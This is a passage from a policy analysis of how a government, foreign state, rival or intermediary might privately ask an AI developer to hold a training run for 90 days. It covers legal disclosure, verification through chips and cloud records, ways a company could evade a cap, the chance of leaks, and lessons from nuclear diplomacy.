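The developer's home government has the most leverage. Washington can restrict exports, withhold contracts and delay the review of the next model. It can also show classified evidence of a danger to executives with security clearance. The developer could lawfully promise to hold back its own training run regardless of what its rivals did. The obstacle is political, since Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. A request would more likely come from one agency with a narrow concern, as the NSA's reportedly did, and the developer could then ask the White House to overrule that agency.

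A friendly foreign government could threaten to restrict the developer's sales in its market, but restrictions would take months to impose and the training run starts next month. Dutch control over ASML's machines is also too slow, because withholding a machine today reduces the supply of chips only later. A friendly government would do better to offer information, such as details of a flaw its testers had found in the developer's current model.

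A rival state could offer to hold back its own developers, but that wouldn't help an American company much if its closest competitor is also American. The rival could also threaten sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which such threats keep AI development slow. For this to work, developers' security must be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough for foreign governments to see and disrupt their work. A developer that used the 90 days to improve its security, as Anthropic says it is doing, would weaken the rival's threat and make it harder for the rival to see that the developer was holding back. A company couldn't settle such a matter by itself and would almost certainly go to its own government.

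An intermediary without power, such as a respected scientist, cannot reward the developer for complying or punish it for refusing. The developer's gain from complying in the earlier inequality is then zero, so it agrees only if it expects to lose nothing from the hold, which means it already wanted to stop. But a scientist might lower the developer's estimate of that loss by showing that the planned run was more dangerous than its staff believed.

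| Asker | Leverage | What the developer could promise | Whom it would probably tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Exports, contracts, reviews, secret evidence | To hold its own run and admit an inspector | Its board |
| Friendly foreign government | Market access, information | The same, after taking legal advice | Its board and Washington |
| Rival state | Its own restraint; sabotage | Nothing without Washington's agreement | Washington, at once |
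| Intermediary | Evidence and reputation | To hold its own run | Anyone it liked |

Under antitrust law, none of the four could safely ask for a promise that depended on what competitors did. An executive who agrees to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction may also have to notify the attorney general first, though ordinary commercial dealings are exempt.

### The board, the investors and the landlord

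A chief executive can change when a training run starts, but a promise that might cost billions would normally go to the board. At Anthropic this means persuading only a few people because, according to thezvi, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh their stated mission against profit, and shareholders would find it hard to sue over a 90-day hold alone.

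A listed company would find it harder to keep a cap private from its investors. American law doesn't require it to announce every important decision at once. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against securities fraud, though they can sue over half-truths. But a listed company must file regular reports, and these may have to mention a delay that is likely to affect revenue. Anthropic listed its delay among the risk factors in its October filing, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and warned that pauses could leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

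According to the filing, the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. If an official had asked for the delay, mentioning only security might have been a half-truth. Kennedy's officials could describe the removal of the Jupiter missiles as modernisation, and even tell Congress there was no deal, without worrying about shareholders. A developer's safest course would be to disclose the delay and say as little as possible about why.

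A developer that rents its chips would not have to explain a training cap to its cloud supplier unless it wanted to change the contract. But the supplier would see that a large reserved cluster was idle or had switched to other work. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so it could be among the first to notice if Anthropic capped its training.

### What an asker could check quietly

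Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual halt to frontier development. According to *The Closing Window*, governments enforcing a general limit would need to prohibit training runs above a threshold of computation, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and inspect one another. The hypothetical asker needs much less, because it has to watch only one company for three months.

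Finding the chips is the easiest part, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Purchase records show where chips went, and satellite images and power connections reveal big sites missing from those records. Barnett also wants governments to require chips that report their own location, but anyone making a request next month could not wait for new hardware.

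An asker can tell from power use whether chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal with a similar limit. An auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be working on an unreported run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, which would protect the company's secrets but leave the auditor unable to tell what the chip was doing. Researchers are developing ways to distinguish training from ordinary use, but Barnett thinks these still need to advance beyond prototypes.

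Cloud records are more useful for checking a cap. They show how many chips a customer reserved together and for how long, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. The cloud supplier could give an auditor a summary without naming the customer's projects. Biden's executive order required companies to report large training runs and data centres, but Trump revoked it, so whoever requests the cap would need the developer's permission or legal authority to get the records.

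An evaluator inside the company could look at the schedule and the cluster. METR's researchers spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, almost as long as the hypothetical hold. According to TechTrenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions are less of a drawback for a party asking privately than for the public, because that party could accept a yes or no from an evaluator it trusted without seeing the evidence.

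In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators said their methods often cannot predict how a model will behave in the real world. This matters less for a training cap, because finding out whether a training run has started is far easier than judging whether a model is safe. NPR also described conflicts of interest and a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies. This is the bigger concern, because a company that controls access could keep evaluators away from the cluster used for the run.

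Which of these methods are available depends on who makes the request. The developer's own government could combine all of them. A foreign government would have satellites, its spies and whatever the developer chose to disclose, and an intermediary would have only those disclosures.

A request made before a training run starts avoids the need to prove that a model has been deleted. Barnett calls such proof an unsolved problem, since training leaves many copies and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte.

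### What would escape

Smaller runs are the most obvious gap. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each achieving 400 trillion operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a tenth of them could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer could use a tenth of its chips to train a model larger than GPT-4. That training run would still be well below 10²⁶ operations, the level at which several governments had proposed or adopted extra scrutiny. The party making the request could set a lower limit, but would then have to check many more runs, including harmless ones.

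The developer could also move work elsewhere by renting chips from another supplier, using a data centre abroad, or spreading a run over several sites that each looked too small to matter. Methods for such distributed training are improving, and leading companies publish research on them. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual traffic that distributed training creates, but a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. Rebuilding a run across scattered sites would probably be more trouble than it was worth during a single 90-day hold, but it might be worthwhile under a cap lasting years.

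Algorithmic research is the hardest to check, because it needs relatively few chips and much of it happens in people's heads. Satellites are of little use for this, as they were for counting warheads. If the computation needed for a given task falls to a third in a year, the same data centre can do three times as much with no visible change.

Barnett proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is conceivable because few people can advance the frontier, but it would be unlikely to stay secret, and it would become much less useful once AI did most of the research. He thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The requesting government could therefore expect to enforce a hold for about ninety days at most if it monitored only chips.

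### Why it would probably leak

Many people would know about the hold without knowing about the request. The staff who schedule the cluster, prepare the data and monitor the run would notice the delay, and a security review would be a believable explanation. An unexpected ban on trading the company's shares would make them wonder whether that was the real reason.

The request itself would have to stay within a much smaller group. In the earlier example, the recipient refused if it thought the chance of exposure was above 25%. If ten people know and act independently, the chance of exposure stays below 25% as long as each has less than a 3% chance of talking. With a hundred people, the limit is 0.3% each, which is very hard to meet over 90 days at a company whose memos reach reporters within hours.

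Staff would also have reasons to talk about the request. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the public letter on pacing, so some would welcome a hold and want rivals pressured to match it. Others would resent it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree with one another, including a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

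A rival state might learn about the hold through spies, even if the public did not. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company's filing warns of insiders, of people who might get jobs under false identities, and of employees whom outsiders could pressure to share data. Such a leak could even help if Washington wanted Beijing to know that an American company had really stopped.

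### How far the nuclear cases carry over

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which methods won't work. Several differences would affect the 90-day request.

A company is in some ways easier to restrain than a state. Israel and Pakistan could refuse Washington's requests and carry on, but an American developer that refuses may receive an order. However, a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a competitor, whereas the request to Taiwan needed only Taiwan's agreement. Competitors separated by 2 points are closely matched, and Hatz cites modelling work which found that close matches make a technology race especially dangerous.

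Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The United States took almost six months to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. At the current pace, frontier AI models gain about 7 index points in that time. The secret talks with Iran lasted 16 months, long enough for a gain of about 19 points. If talks about a training run took that long, the model would be on sale long before they ended.

India and South Africa had to prepare their nuclear tests outdoors, where satellites could photograph the shafts. An AI developer needs no outdoor test site, and can use a finished model internally for months. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore watch the same data centre and disagree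 about whether the training there was dangerous.

Belfield found that each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list had between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips had only one to three. An asker with influence over those few companies could limit future training runs more easily than governments ever limited uranium equipment. The asker couldn't stop the hypothetical run this way, because the developer already has its chips.

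Some nuclear history is evidence against secrecy. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but they negotiated those treaties openly. Hatz also reports a warning from researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Iran's cap began with secret talks but lasted because inspectors could confirm it publicly.

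### Alone, in parallel or by rule

A private request alone is most likely to work when the hold is shorter than the developer's lead, or when the developer already has a reason to stop. On the September figures, a ninety-day hold would be longer than the lead. The home government could offer secret evidence and a quiet inspection, but it could not tell the developer whether its rival will stop too, which is what the developer most wants to know.

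The government could instead ask both leading developers in private and let each announce its own hold, as Washington and Moscow each announced their own production cuts in 1964. If Alberto is right that other companies will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, two holds would cover most of the frontier for a while. If each developer is 90% likely to comply, there is an 81% chance that both will, compared with 59% for all five recipients in the earlier example.

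The steps could also be smaller. Suppose the leader publicly pauses its training run for 30 days, which could reduce its lead by up to 1.2 points. If the follower does the same, the gap stays the same and both can continue. If the follower keeps training, the leader resumes with a lead of about 0.8 points. The leader should move first, because the follower has no lead to risk. Each announcement would have to state the size of the run, the date and who would confirm the pause, or it would be as hard to check as Khrushchev's promise of a "substantial" cut. Two similar announcements after calls from the same official would still raise antitrust concerns.

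A public rule would give each developer an assurance that a private request can't provide. Belfield suggests requiring companies first to notify the government before a frontier run, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to obtain approval. Amodei's proposed law would also require a risk assessment when a run starts, according to Mynavi News. An evaluator could still report to officials in confidence, so the public rule wouldn't expose the company's secrets.

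A freeze on new training runs between two dates would hurt a developer about to start one and spare a rival that had started the week before. A 90-day wait before every large run would treat them more equally. Under either rule, American companies would still lose time against China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI, so 90 days would use up a quarter to half of that lead.

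Companies could also comply only on paper. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but follows a separate policy, and less willing companies could easily game a required risk report.

Congress might not pass a rule that covers training. TechTrenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic was promoting on Capitol Hill in October, before Amodei published his broader proposals. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Officials worried about a training run that hadn't started would have had little evidence to show the judge, and would probably have called the chief executive instead.
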